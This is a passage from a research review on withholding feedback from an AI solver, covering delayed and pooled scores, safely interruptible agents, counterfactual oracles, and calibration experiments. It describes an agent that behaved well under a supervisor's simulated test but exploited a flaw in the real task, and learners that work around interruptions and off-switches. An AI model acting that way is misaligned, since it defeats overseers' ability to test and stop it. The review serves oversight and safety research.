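These are worst-case limits, and actual losses are usually smaller. They also assume that success rates stay fixed, that each verdict is labelled with the attempt it belongs to, and that the delay doesn't depend on the verdict. A real solver may not meet these assumptions. A solver in training keeps changing, so its success rates don't stay fixed. If the verifier stops at the first failing test, it reports on bad programs sooner than good ones. The solver then receives verdicts on its failures first, and its estimate of its own success rate is too low for a while.

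Delay increases regret more if the rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, which theorists call the adversarial case. Joulani and colleagues handle this by running several copies of the learner, each of which waits for its own verdict before it acts again. A delay of 99 rounds requires 100 copies, each learning from a hundredth of the rounds. If regret normally grows with the square root of the number of rounds, total regret becomes ten times as large. Later bounds have a separate term for delay. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025) gives the optimal order of regret for K methods over n rounds as √(Kn) + √D, where D is the sum of all the delays.

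Delaying verdicts does little harm to learning because every verdict still arrives, but this also means that delay conceals little in the long run. UCB1 chooses among methods by comparing its past success rates with each, so it has to calculate the kind of self-knowledge that the designers want to keep from the solver. A late score is withheld only from the attempt or session that ended before it arrived. If the controller wipes the solver's context before the score arrives, the score can reach the solver only through training.

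The controller could also blur the scores by pooling them. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner that sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round, not which attempts earned them. The algorithm tries each method in turn for a long stretch, so that nearly all the reward arriving in that time comes from that method. It then drops the methods that do clearly worse and repeats with longer stretches.

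The regret is at most on the order of √(Kn log K) + K × (average delay). This is essentially no worse than when every verdict comes labelled, provided the learner knows the average delay and an upper limit on the delay, and that limit isn't too large compared with n. In simulations over 250,000 rounds, with two methods that succeeded 50% and 60% of the time, the regret with pooled verdicts settled at a constant multiple of the regret with labelled ones.

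A pooled score such as "131 of your last 200 programs passed" gives the solver its success rate and hides only which programs failed. A learner that can choose to repeat one action for long stretches can recover much of this hidden information too. Pike-Burke and colleagues note that without such control or further information, working out which action earned which reward would be hopeless. A controller that mixes the tasks and wipes the solver's memory could therefore hide which of the solver's habits cause failures, but the solver then couldn't use the scores to correct those habits.

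### Interruptions that the learner ignores

The closest theory for hidden truncation comes from work on robots with an off switch. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it back in, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for going outside to about 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its designers wanted it to prefer the boxes outside and accept being carried in.

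Orseau and Armstrong first treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. An interruption scheme has three parts: a rule for when to interrupt, a policy for the agent to follow while interrupted, and a probability θ that an interruption takes hold when the rule calls for one. An agent's ordinary policy is safely interruptible if, for any rule and any interruption policy, θ can be raised towards 1 over time in some way that still lets the ordinary policy become optimal for the task without interruptions. Such an agent eventually acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

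Q-learning meets this definition because of how it updates its estimates. After an action, it adds the reward it just received to the discounted value of the best action available next:

reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An interruption may force the robot to do something else next, but this doesn't affect the formula. Q-learning therefore still values a trip outside by the reward for the box the robot could have carried in.

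Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the next action that the agent actually takes:

reward + γ × (value of the action taken next)

If a person keeps interrupting the robot outside, Sarsa includes the lost reward in its value for going outside. Orseau and Armstrong use a small example to prove that Sarsa fails the definition. One choice always gives a reward of 0.9 and never leads to an interruption. The other always gives a reward of 1, but leads to a place where an interruption can force a move that gives no reward. If γ is 0.5, always taking the first choice has a value of 1.8. Always taking the second has a value of 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if interruptions take effect at least half the time. Sarsa therefore settles on the first choice and never goes where it could be interrupted. The fix is simply to update Sarsa's estimates using an action drawn from its ordinary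 policy instead of the action it was forced to take.

The proofs require a finite number of situations that can all be reached from one another, bounded rewards, suitable learning rates, and endless exploration of every action in every situation. The last condition is awkward for hidden truncation, because interruptions must sometimes fail to take effect. Under one schedule that Orseau and Armstrong prove sufficient, θ is 1 − 1/log t at step t, so about 7% of interruptions would still have to fail after a million steps. For the hotel solver, the controller would have to let some attempts run past 20,000 tokens and score them in full, because stopping every long attempt would give the solver no evidence of what finishing would have earned.

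Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly without estimating the value of each action, could easily meet the definition. GRPO is one of these methods. Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that the answer depends on the objective the algorithm optimises. Algorithms that maximise the total reward they observe learn to work around interruptions. Training a language model on outcome rewards probably falls into this group, since it compares whole attempts by their final scores.

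In one experiment, an agent chose between a real task and a simulated one, and could exploit a flaw in either for extra reward. If it chose the real task, a supervisor first tested its policy in simulation and shut it down if it exploited the flaw there. Evolution strategies, a method that maximises observed reward, produced an agent that behaved well in simulation and exploited the flaw in the real task. Q-learning produced one that exploited the flaw in both, so the supervisor consistently caught it and it earned little reward.

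A solver trained in the same way as the Q-learning agent would therefore ignore interruptions and keep writing 30,000-token answers that the controller cuts off at 20,000, even if a shorter method would have solved the problem. Langlois and Everitt found a related problem in a game in which an agent could drink whisky on the way to its goal. Drinking gave a small reward but made many of the agent's later moves random. The algorithms that left their off switch alone also drank the whisky, because they ignored its effect on their later actions just as they ignored the supervisor's effect.

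Interruptions can also affect agents that nobody interrupts. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but doesn't dare when Bob's car is close behind. Both cars get more reward for going fast, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely even when it snows.

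El Mhamdi and colleagues propose a different definition for such groups, which requires that every agent keep exploring and that what an agent learns from a given action in a given situation not depend on the interruptions. Q-learning agents can satisfy this definition if they see everyone's actions, but not if they see only their own. For example, if two agents earn a reward for making the same choice, and someone keeps forcing one of them to choose differently, the other learns that its own choice earns little reward. The same could happen to a solver that trains alongside a second model that writes its tests, if the controller keeps interrupting the second model.

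Their remedy is to tell each agent when any agent has been interrupted and delete those steps from its experience before it learns. Leaving cut-off answers out of a language model's training is a similar idea. For a solver, only the training software needs this signal, so nothing about the interruption has to appear in the solver's context.

Deletion can introduce its own bias, however. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that deleting every step that leads to some situation would teach an agent that it can't get there. Their proof rules this out by assuming that, given the situation and the actions, an interruption doesn't depend on what happens next. A length limit breaks this assumption if a whole attempt is treated as a single action. Suppose one method finishes within the limit 30% of the time and is then always right, while another always finishes and is right 80% of the time. If the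 cut-off attempts are deleted, the first method appears to succeed every time, so training favours it even though it solves only 30% of problems and the second solves 80%.

These theorems concern the behaviour a learning rule pushes an agent towards, and they don't show that a capable model can't work out that something interrupts it. An agent could predict every interruption perfectly and still be safely interruptible, provided it chose the actions that would be best if there were no further interruptions. The proofs for Q-learning also concern a table of values, which can't reason about why an episode ended. A language model that has read about context limits might infer from a half-finished file in its working directory that it has one, whatever its training rewarded. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to future work, and warned that a network might overfit to the situations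 that interruptions push it into.

### Rewards only when nobody reads the answer

A system can also withhold the reward itself. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) introduces the counterfactual oracle, which answers as if nobody would read its answer. In a small random fraction of episodes, the system hides the answer from everyone, an automatic process waits for the actual outcome, and the oracle receives a reward for accuracy. In all other episodes, the system switches the oracle off with a reward of zero before people read the answer. The oracle therefore can't earn reward by influencing its readers.

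The reward in the hidden episodes is a proper scoring rule, such as minus the squared error, under which an honest best estimate earns the most on average. The oracle therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads its prediction. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the prediction was 6. The network's error fell to zero in the hidden episodes, but in the others profits were 30% above the predictions because the predictions had raised them.

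This design gives the oracle no reason to manipulate anyone, even if it knows exactly how the scheme works. The oracle gets rewards less often, but they carry as much information about its accuracy as any other rewards would.

The main drawback is that rewards are scarce. The oracle learns only from hidden episodes, so hiding 1% of answers yields one training example per 100 questions. An oracle that needs 50,000 scored attempts would have to answer five million questions. If the controller also flipped a quarter of the verdicts, the oracle would need about four times as many questions. Hiding more answers would speed up training, but people couldn't use those answers. They also can't simply ask a second oracle the hidden question, because the first might anticipate this and base its answer on people reading the second oracle's answer.

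The shortage is less serious for programming than for forecasting. A developer can generate practice tasks whose answers nobody needs, check the solver's answers automatically, and train on as many tasks as the available computing power allows. The solver could then work on real tasks without any reward. But the practice tasks have to be ones that can be scored automatically, and they have to resemble the real tasks closely enough for the training to carry over. For example, practice on invented hotels may not prepare the solver to write a booking program for an unusual real one.

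## What models learn about themselves from success and failure

Counting arguments and learning theory put upper bounds on what a solver could learn about itself from its verdicts. Researchers mostly use success prediction to measure how much language models actually learn. They ask a model how likely it is to solve a task, then compare its estimate with the result of its attempt. If its estimates improve after it reads some verdicts, it has probably learned something from them about its own error rate.

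A model's estimates of its chance of solving each task can be accurate in two separate ways. Their average can match the model's actual success rate. A model that expects to solve 80% of its tasks and solves 50% is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The estimates can also distinguish tasks the model can solve from tasks it can't, which researchers measure with AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen solvable task got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolvable one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. A model that gives 90% to every solvable task and 80% to every unsolvable one has a perfect AUROC, but if half the tasks are solvable it is still overconfident by 35 points.

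*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of what verdicts teach a model about itself. Its first experiment measured a baseline without feedback. Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of success on each of 1,140 short Python tasks and, separately, wrote the programs. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most could tell the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't better than chance. More capable models were not generally better at this, except within the Claude family. The models therefore had some self-knowledge before receiving any verdicts, and the leak is only what the verdicts add to it.

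### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, each model played a software contractor who receives nine offers in a row, each for one Python task. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program, earning $1 if the program passed its tests and losing $1 if it failed. The offers, decisions, programs, verdicts and running profit all stayed in the context window. The verdicts were pass/fail, so a model whose program was rejected learned only that at least one test had failed. A model that declined a contract never found out whether it would have succeeded.

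Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every tested model had solved and 193 that every tested model had failed. They ran one trial for each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks in a sequence of nine. Every contract therefore had a 50% chance of being solvable, whatever had come before. Accepting every contract or accepting at random would earn nothing on average, while perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

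Some models became much more selective. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half of its contracts, the rate perfect foresight would produce, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first. GPT 4.1 kept accepting contracts at nearly the same rate and made roughly zero profit. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

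All the models stayed overconfident. Even on the ninth contract, their average estimated chance of success was above 50%, although half the tasks were unsolvable. AUROC rose only slightly for most models, did not improve for Sonnet 3.5, and fell for several smaller models.

A model can earn more without getting better at telling tasks apart. Suppose it accepts 98% of solvable contracts and 90% of unsolvable ones, earning about 4 cents per contract. If it becomes more selective and accepts 65% of the solvable ones and 35% of the others, it earns 15 cents. Both patterns are possible with the same AUROC of about 0.7. The model could already tell the tasks apart to some extent when it was accepting nearly all of them.

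Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its stated chance of success. Barkan and colleagues explain this by showing that each model fairly consistently accepted contracts when its stated chance was above a threshold and declined them when it was below. If many estimates lie just above the threshold, a small drop in confidence turns many acceptances into refusals. The models' choices were also roughly what a risk-averse person with the same beliefs would make. The stated estimates predicted what the models did, which is some evidence that they reflected beliefs the models acted on.

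Some models therefore became more cautious in general from the verdicts but learned little about which tasks they could do. A solver that learns the same way would learn that it fails more often than it predicted, but not that it fails on departure dates in particular.

But the experiment was a poor test of that second kind of learning, because it used only solvable tasks that every tested model solved and unsolvable tasks that every tested model failed. (Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.1 came out later, so the researchers replaced any tasks on which those two broke the pattern.) A model could have raised its AUROC just by learning which tasks are hard for language models, and it couldn't have learned from any contract about a weakness that the other models didn't share. Each model also saw at most eight verdicts before its last decision. A solver might learn more about its own peculiarities from a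 longer run on tasks where models differ.

The instructions may also have contributed to what the models learned. The models were told to remember their failures and to treat any accepted contract that failed as a sign of overconfidence, and after every contract they were reminded to reflect on past results. No comparison group got the same reminders without the verdicts, and a model might learn less from a verifier that sent only "failed". But GPT 4.1 barely changed despite this prompting, so a model can have verdicts in its context and make little use of them. Barkan and colleagues also turned off the models' hidden reasoning in this experiment, because a model that could reason privately might solve the task before estimating its chances. A solver that reasons at length might learn more from the same eight verdicts.

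This experiment doesn't test most of the self-knowledge that worries designers of an ignorant solver. The first line of the instructions told each model that it was a language model working as a contractor, so the models couldn't learn from the verdicts that they were AIs or that something was checking their work. A solver doesn't need that knowledge to predict success well, because it could estimate the chance that a given program works without knowing who or what wrote it.

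This kind of leak is easy to stop. The weights never changed, so starting each contract in a fresh context would have removed everything the models had learned during the experiment.

The researchers also didn't vary the detail of the feedback. *Seq@K* (2026) does, giving coding models either a bare notice that the program failed or the failed tests, but it measures only how many tasks they solve. Its standard prompt also includes the attempt number and every earlier attempt, so the solver gets plenty of information about itself in either case. Asking the models to estimate their chance of success before each attempt would measure self-knowledge in the same runs and show whether they learn more about their weaknesses from the failed tests than from the bare notice.

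### Estimates during long tasks

An agent gets feedback from the results of its commands as well as from verdicts. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models about 500 real software problems, with up to 70 tool calls per problem. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem. It could see the results of its commands, but got no verdict on the final fix.

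The estimates mostly did not improve as the models worked on each problem, although the researchers had expected them to. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less so. Only four of the ten models could distinguish their successes from their failures significantly better after submitting a fix than after their first tool call. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

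The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below where it had started. Their confidence grew quickly on problems they went on to solve, which raised AUROC. On problems they went on to fail, their confidence grew more slowly but kept growing, which closed the gap between the two groups and lowered AUROC again. A model can apparently read pages of output about its own work and mostly conclude that the work is going well. Several Sonnet models improved their AUROC considerably when the researchers asked them to review the submitted fix, so their context already contained some relevant evidence that they had not been using.

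Small models may be even worse at predicting their own failures. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter agent on simulated household tasks, text games and online shopping. The agent's step-by-step estimates had AUROCs of 0.52, 0.58 and 0.46, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Training that rewarded accurate estimates improved them greatly.

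For someone who wants an ignorant solver this is moderately good news, because the output of a solver's own tools seems to teach it less about its chances than one might fear. But the tools in this experiment still revealed a lot that success estimates don't measure. Each request for an estimate told the model how many of its 70 tool calls it had used, so it knew about its limit from the start. (How agents behave when they sense such a limit is a separate question.)

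### A summary of past results

A controller might also give the solver a summary of its record. Fang, Zhao and Cheng (2025), in *Credence Calibration Game?*, tested this with a quiz. A model answered up to 50 two-choice questions, stated its confidence in each answer, and won or lost points based on its confidence and whether it was right. They then put the model's record into its prompt and gave it a different test of either exam questions or trivia.

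Expected calibration error measures the gap between confidence and accuracy. It groups answers by stated confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size. For two Llama and two Qwen models on two tests, the record lowered the error in all eight cases, by 5 to 13 percentage points. AUROC rose in six cases, by up to 0.07, and fell in two. The models remained badly overconfident on the exam questions, where the larger Qwen model's error fell from 52 points to 39 with one scoring rule and 41 with the other.

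Five quiz questions produced much of the effect. On the exam questions, they lowered the smaller Qwen model's error by 11 points, compared with 10 points for 50 quiz questions. Five verdicts are weak evidence about an error rate, so such a large change in the model's confidence is surprising. The likely reason is that the record also listed the model's accuracy and average confidence after each question, followed by a comment such as "You are currently overconfident." The model could follow this hint without working anything out from its results.

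In a later version of the paper, Fang and colleagues tested the record separately from a second change, which asked the model to reason step by step. Across four models and three sets of questions, the record alone lowered the average error from 31.1 points to 27.9 and raised the average AUROC from 0.641 to 0.658. Together, the two changes lowered the average error to 13.0. The record alone had a small effect, again mostly on the overall level of confidence.

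Besides prompting this caution, the record lowered accuracy on the exam questions by about 2 to 4 points in every case in the first version of the paper. The controller would have little reason to include such a record, which gives the solver information about itself but doesn't help it solve anything.

### Newer models, with missing and false verdicts

Most of these models are now old, but newer ones also misjudge themselves. *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that every model it tested was overconfident before starting tasks in a command-line terminal. On the easier of two tests, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder test, the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell.

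*LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined how 18 models use feedback that is incomplete and sometimes wrong. In each session, a model answered 50 exam questions drawn from 20 subjects, and a simulated user replied to each answer. The user was an expert in only three subjects. In the others, the user might accept a wrong answer or give no clear verdict. After the session, the model read the record and estimated its accuracy in each subject.

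For 15 of the 18 models, estimates based on the record were less accurate than those the same model gave without it. GPT-5.5's average error was 14 points without the record and 16 with it, while GLM-5's rose from 10 points to 43. Not every model was overconfident without the record. Several recent Claude models underestimated their accuracy by 15 to 23 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro underestimated its own by 68 points. On a second set of exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average estimate was almost exactly right. A model's self-assessment can evidently change a lot from one test to another, which is a reason to be careful with any single measurement.

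Yin and colleagues gave three models a complete record of 398 questions, first with accurate verdicts and then with 30% of the verdicts flipped at random, to separate the effect of false verdicts from that of missing ones. This is close to a direct test of a score with added noise.

| Model | Average error with accurate verdicts | Average error with 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.1 points | 28.5 points |
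| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.5 points | 24.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.5 points | 11.4 points |

The two strong models could summarise an accurate record almost perfectly, but noise made their estimates much less accurate. Both answered about 93% of questions correctly in the main experiment. Flipping 30% of the verdicts would make this look like 67%, and that 26-point drop is close to the errors they made, so they seem to have taken the verdicts more or less at face value. The weaker Qwen model's estimates improved, perhaps because noise pulls every apparent success rate towards 50% and its true rate was about 61%.

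So noise can hide a solver's success rate in practice, even when a good statistician who knew how often verdicts were flipped could still work it out. But a strong solver that trusts the verdicts would wrongly believe that it fails a third of the time, when it actually fails one time in fourteen. This may be acceptable if the designer only wants to keep the solver from knowing its real error rate, but it is probably worse than giving no feedback if the designer wants the solver not to think about its errors at all.

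Missing verdicts hid more than false ones in the main experiment. Yin and colleagues pooled each model's sessions and simply counted the favourable replies in each subject. This gave an average error of 14.8 points. Correcting all the false verdicts lowered it to 11.4, and supplying the missing ones removed the rest. (The last step had to bring the error to zero, because the full count is also what they scored the estimates against.)

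Missing verdicts can also bias a model's record of its own performance. Qwen-Max got a clear verdict less often when it was right than when it was wrong, so its record made it look weaker than it was. A controller that reports only failures would create the same bias, unless the solver treats no reply as success.

The study also helps explain why models learn their general level more easily than their particular strengths. Fifty questions over 20 subjects leave two or three per subject, and with so few verdicts even a capable solver often can't learn much about its particular strengths. For 14 of the 18 models, using the overall average for every subject was more accurate than any of four statistical methods that estimated each subject separately. A better procedure for reading the users' replies reduced this to 11 models. In a further test, which used the true results on four questions per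 subject to predict the next four, the results by subject predicted better than the overall success rate in only two of six cases.

Summarizing the verdicts for the solver removes this protection. When the researchers gave the models their true accuracy in each subject, all 18 repeated the figures without error. A controller that reports "62% on dates, 91% on sorting" gives the solver figures it would otherwise have to work out by counting raw verdicts.

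### Whom a model blames for a failure

How much a solver learns about itself from a rejection also depends on whether it believes the verdict. A solver that knows some verdicts are false could blame the verifier and keep the same opinion of itself. The closest experiment is in Mao's *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). Mao had three small models repeatedly call a tool and made it fail at rates from one call in five to one in 10,000. For the rarest failures, Mao wrote most of the earlier successes into the model's context instead of running the calls. The models gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 and an explanation.

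The models reacted very differently to the same event. When Mao immediately told them about a failure and asked for an explanation, Llama's confidence was zero in all 35 cases. Qwen's averaged 76 and stayed near 90 for the three lowest failure rates. Mistral's swung between almost 0 and almost 100. When the models had to notice the failure themselves, all three were more confident on average, with Llama at 33, Qwen at 99 and Mistral at 59.

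These results don't show whether the models attributed the failure to the tool, which had caused it, or to themselves, because Mao didn't ask them. Llama's confidence of zero could have referred to the tool, its own work or its explanation. The models also made no predictions that could be used to check whether their confidence was accurate. In some sessions, Llama gave confidence scores without being asked, and these fell step by step from 100 to 0. Mao suggests that Llama may have been continuing a pattern in its own text, in which case the falling scores would not be evidence of self-knowledge.

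A smaller result suggests that a solver may not recognise a failure when the verdict is withheld, even if it can see the evidence. When Qwen had to notice the failure itself, in two of three cases it correctly described the faulty output but concluded that nothing unusual had happened. When Mao told the models that a failure had occurred, all three called it unusual every time.

To test whether a solver blames itself or the verifier for a rejection, researchers could tell it that a given fraction of verdicts are false, vary that fraction, and measure how far its success estimates fall after each rejection. A good reasoner would lower its estimates less as the fraction rose, and not at all once half the verdicts were false. GPT-5.5's errors with flipped verdicts suggest that models don't make this adjustment unprompted, but a solver that knew about the false verdicts might.

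## What a solver loses when it is told only pass or fail

Pass/fail feedback is a fairly mild restriction, since the solver still learns that it failed and misses only the reason. In experiments, telling the solver the reason has raised the share of problems it solves by between zero and about 25 percentage points.

### GPT-4 on four puzzles

The fullest comparison, *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024), tested GPT-4, which is now long out of date, on 100 problems of each of four kinds. The model had up to 15 rounds per problem and a sound verifier, which never accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

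- Game of 24: combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24.
- Graph colouring: colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, using as few colours as possible.
- Blocksworld: list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another.
- Mystery Blocksworld: the same puzzle with its words disguised, so that moves have names like "succumb".

In three conditions, the solver saw all its earlier answers with a reply to each. The reply gave only the verdict in one condition, the first error in another and every error in the third. In a fourth condition, resampling, the solver started each new try with a fresh context.

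| Puzzle | Single attempt | Pass/fail | First error | All errors | Resampling, 15 tries | Resampling, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

In three of the puzzles, more detailed feedback made no difference beyond the few points that chance can produce on 100 problems. In Blocksworld, the solver solved 27 more problems with first-error feedback than with only pass or fail, which is far too many to be chance. This result doesn't really fit the conclusion of Stechly and colleagues, who stress the small differences and attribute most of the improvement to having enough guesses and a sound verifier.

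The contents of the replies probably explain much of the pattern. In Game of 24, the error report gives the value of the solver's expression, such as 12 instead of 24. The solver could have calculated that value itself, and the value gives little hint about which other expression would equal 24. In graph colouring, the report names two linked points with the same colour, but recolouring one of them can easily cause a clash elsewhere. In Blocksworld, the report names the first impossible move and the unmet condition that rules it out. Every earlier move works, so the solver can keep those moves and repair the rest of its plan.

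Mystery Blocksworld has the same logic and kind of error report as Blocksworld, yet GPT-4 solved only 8% of its problems with first-error feedback. The model apparently couldn't plan well enough in the disguised vocabulary to use the report.

Resampling solved 68% of the Blocksworld problems, although the solver learned nothing between tries. GPT-4's answers were sampled with some randomness, so the same prompt produced different plans, and a problem counted as solved if the verifier found one correct plan among the 15. Choosing the most common of 15 answers without a verifier solved only 42%. If GPT-4 had a 40% chance of solving each problem on every try, 15 tries would have solved practically all of them. They solved far fewer because some problems were much harder than others, and ten more tries added only four percentage points. With first-error feedback, GPT-4 solved 15 more problems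 than it did in 25 blind tries, so the feedback must have helped with some problems that guessing had almost no chance of solving.

Resampling also reduces the amount of text the solver processes, because the prompt never grows. If each failed round adds as much text as the original prompt, a solver given its whole history processes 120 prompts' worth of text over 15 rounds, while one that starts fresh each round processes 15.

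An earlier experiment shows how uncertain the Blocksworld gap is. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) also used GPT-4 and a sound verifier, but tried each kind of feedback on only 50 problems. GPT-4 solved 74% with pass/fail feedback and 86% with either kind of error report. The gap was 12 points instead of 27, and with 50 problems it could be chance. Pass/fail runs also took more attempts on average, 5.4 compared with 4.2 for first-error feedback. Valmeekam and colleagues turned off sampling randomness, so resampling would have given the same plan every time. A controller that relies on blind retries needs some randomness.

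### Stronger solvers on contest problems

Later studies cover parts of this comparison with better models. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduced ARBITER, a model trained to verify competitive programming solutions. ARBITER takes a problem and a candidate program and runs its own tests, without access to the official ones. It then returns up to three things: a verdict, a diagnosis in words, and a counterexample, which is a short program that generates an input meant to make the candidate fail.

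The researchers used problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad contests. Two solvers revised the same eight starting programs for each problem, up to eight times each. In one condition, a solver saw only its previous program. In another, it also saw the official judge's verdict and score, and in the rest it saw some combination of ARBITER's outputs. These are the average scores out of 100 on the 12 hardest problems, counting the best of up to eight submissions.

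| What the solver saw besides its previous program | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.5 | 16.6 |
| Official verdict and score | 35.5 | 17.4 |
| ARBITER's verdict and counterexample | 35.8 | 13.4 |
| ARBITER's verdict and diagnosis | 39.1 | 20.1 |
| All three ARBITER outputs | 38.3 | 19.3 |

The official verdict and score raised GPT-OSS's result by seven points and Qwen's by less than one. A diagnosis added about three more points for each, even though ARBITER's verdicts are predictions and sometimes wrong; it accepted about 10% of GPT-OSS's faulty programs. With only 12 problems, differences of this size are suggestive at best, but the diagnosis also helped both solvers more than the official feedback did on the two easier groups.

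None of these conditions is strictly pass/fail. The official judge distinguishes a wrong answer from a program that is too slow, and the score shows how much of the problem the program solves. With bare pass/fail feedback, GPT-OSS would presumably score between 28.5 and 35.5.

The counterexample was much less useful than the diagnosis. The diagnosis did better in 10 of the 12 combinations of solver, difficulty and number of submissions, and adding the counterexample to it didn't consistently improve results. On the hardest problems, Qwen scored lower with the verdict and counterexample than with no feedback. A failing input shows that something is wrong, but the solver still has to find which line of code caused the failure.

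A good diagnosis can include both the cause of a bug and its fix. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of ARBITER's diagnoses and found 83% correct. Of the 163 that correctly identified a bug, 82% located its cause in the code and 54% also included a fix. In one case, the solver's program updated a record before looking up its old value, so it used the new owner as the previous one. The diagnosis identified the two operations and gave the fix, which was to swap them. Part of the gain therefore comes from a second model solving part of the problem, and a verifier that only runs tests could not provide that part.

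ARBITER also used far more computation than the official judge. A review averaged between 35,000 and 47,000 tokens on the benchmarks Deng and colleagues used to evaluate it. They did not match the computation across conditions, so the table can't show whether using the same tokens for extra attempts would have worked better.

They also tried GPT-OSS on the six problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. Its expected score was 385.46 points with ARBITER's feedback and 334.6 with the official judge's, and the gold medal threshold was 361.12. But more detailed replies were not ARBITER's only advantage. Every reply from the official judge used up a submission, so GPT-OSS started only ten programs per problem in that condition and revised each a few times. ARBITER's reviews used no submissions, so GPT-OSS could start 50 programs for each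 part of a problem. Computation was again not matched between the two conditions.

This result matters to a controller mainly when accurate verdicts are scarce, for instance because each one requires a laboratory experiment or a day of simulation. Verdicts are not scarce when the verifier is a test suite that runs in seconds.

### Local errors

Mathematics provides a smaller example. *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck et al., 2025) collects 121 competition problems that ask for an object with certain properties, such as a ten-by-ten matrix with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers elsewhere and a rank of at most 3. Software can easily check such an object and report what is wrong with it, for example that the rank is too high. The reasoning model o3-mini solved 60.54% of the problems when it received feedback only on the format of its answers, and 66.94% when it also received detailed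 feedback from the verifier.

This experiment had no pass/fail condition, so the 6.4-point gain combines the benefit of detailed feedback with the benefit of retrying after a wrong answer. Pass/fail feedback might have produced most of the gain. Balunović and colleagues later reported 82.0% for GPT-5, so switching to a better solver helped considerably more than the detailed feedback did.

Feedback on format helped o3-mini more than feedback on mathematics. It raised accuracy by about 15 points, because the model often gave answers that the software couldn't read. Such errors are easy to fix once pointed out, and they are unrelated to the problem's difficulty.

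Programming errors show a similar pattern. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (June 2026), Zhang and Kothari gave four models up to ten rounds on 32 hard problems from the practice site LeetCode, in both Python and Java. After each failure, the model received an error message or a failing test, along with its earlier attempts. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, kept improving over the ten rounds, while DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini, which don't, often stopped improving after one or two.

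The researchers counted an error as fixed if the next program passed more tests. By this measure, the models fixed 88% of compile errors and 83% of crashes in Python, where the message usually points to a line. (In Java they fixed only 4 of 17 crashes.) The models fixed about 35% of wrong answers and 20% of programs that ran too slowly. On one problem about paths in a tree, DeepSeek-R1's program was too slow in all ten rounds, although it passed more than 99% of the tests each time.

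The advantage of the reasoning models depended on what the reply contained. For wrong answers, the reply included the failing test with the expected and actual outputs. The reasoning models fixed 52% to 60% of these errors, compared with 24% to 31% for the others. For slow programs, the reply was just an instruction to make the algorithm faster, and the reasoning models fixed 23%, compared with 18% for the others. This suggests a stronger solver gets more out of a specific reply. But slow programs are also harder to repair, because they often need a different algorithm.

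Zhang and Kothari did not include a pass/fail or resampling condition either. They chose the 32 problems because the models had often failed them, so even without feedback, a second attempt would have done better than the first because some of the earlier failures were bad luck. The reasoning models may also just be better at guessing again. Their steady improvement therefore shows that repeated attempts with detailed feedback work well for them, but not how much of the improvement comes from the detail.

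### Withholding test results entirely

Two studies from 2026 compared detailed feedback with no feedback from the relevant checks, and they got nearly opposite results.

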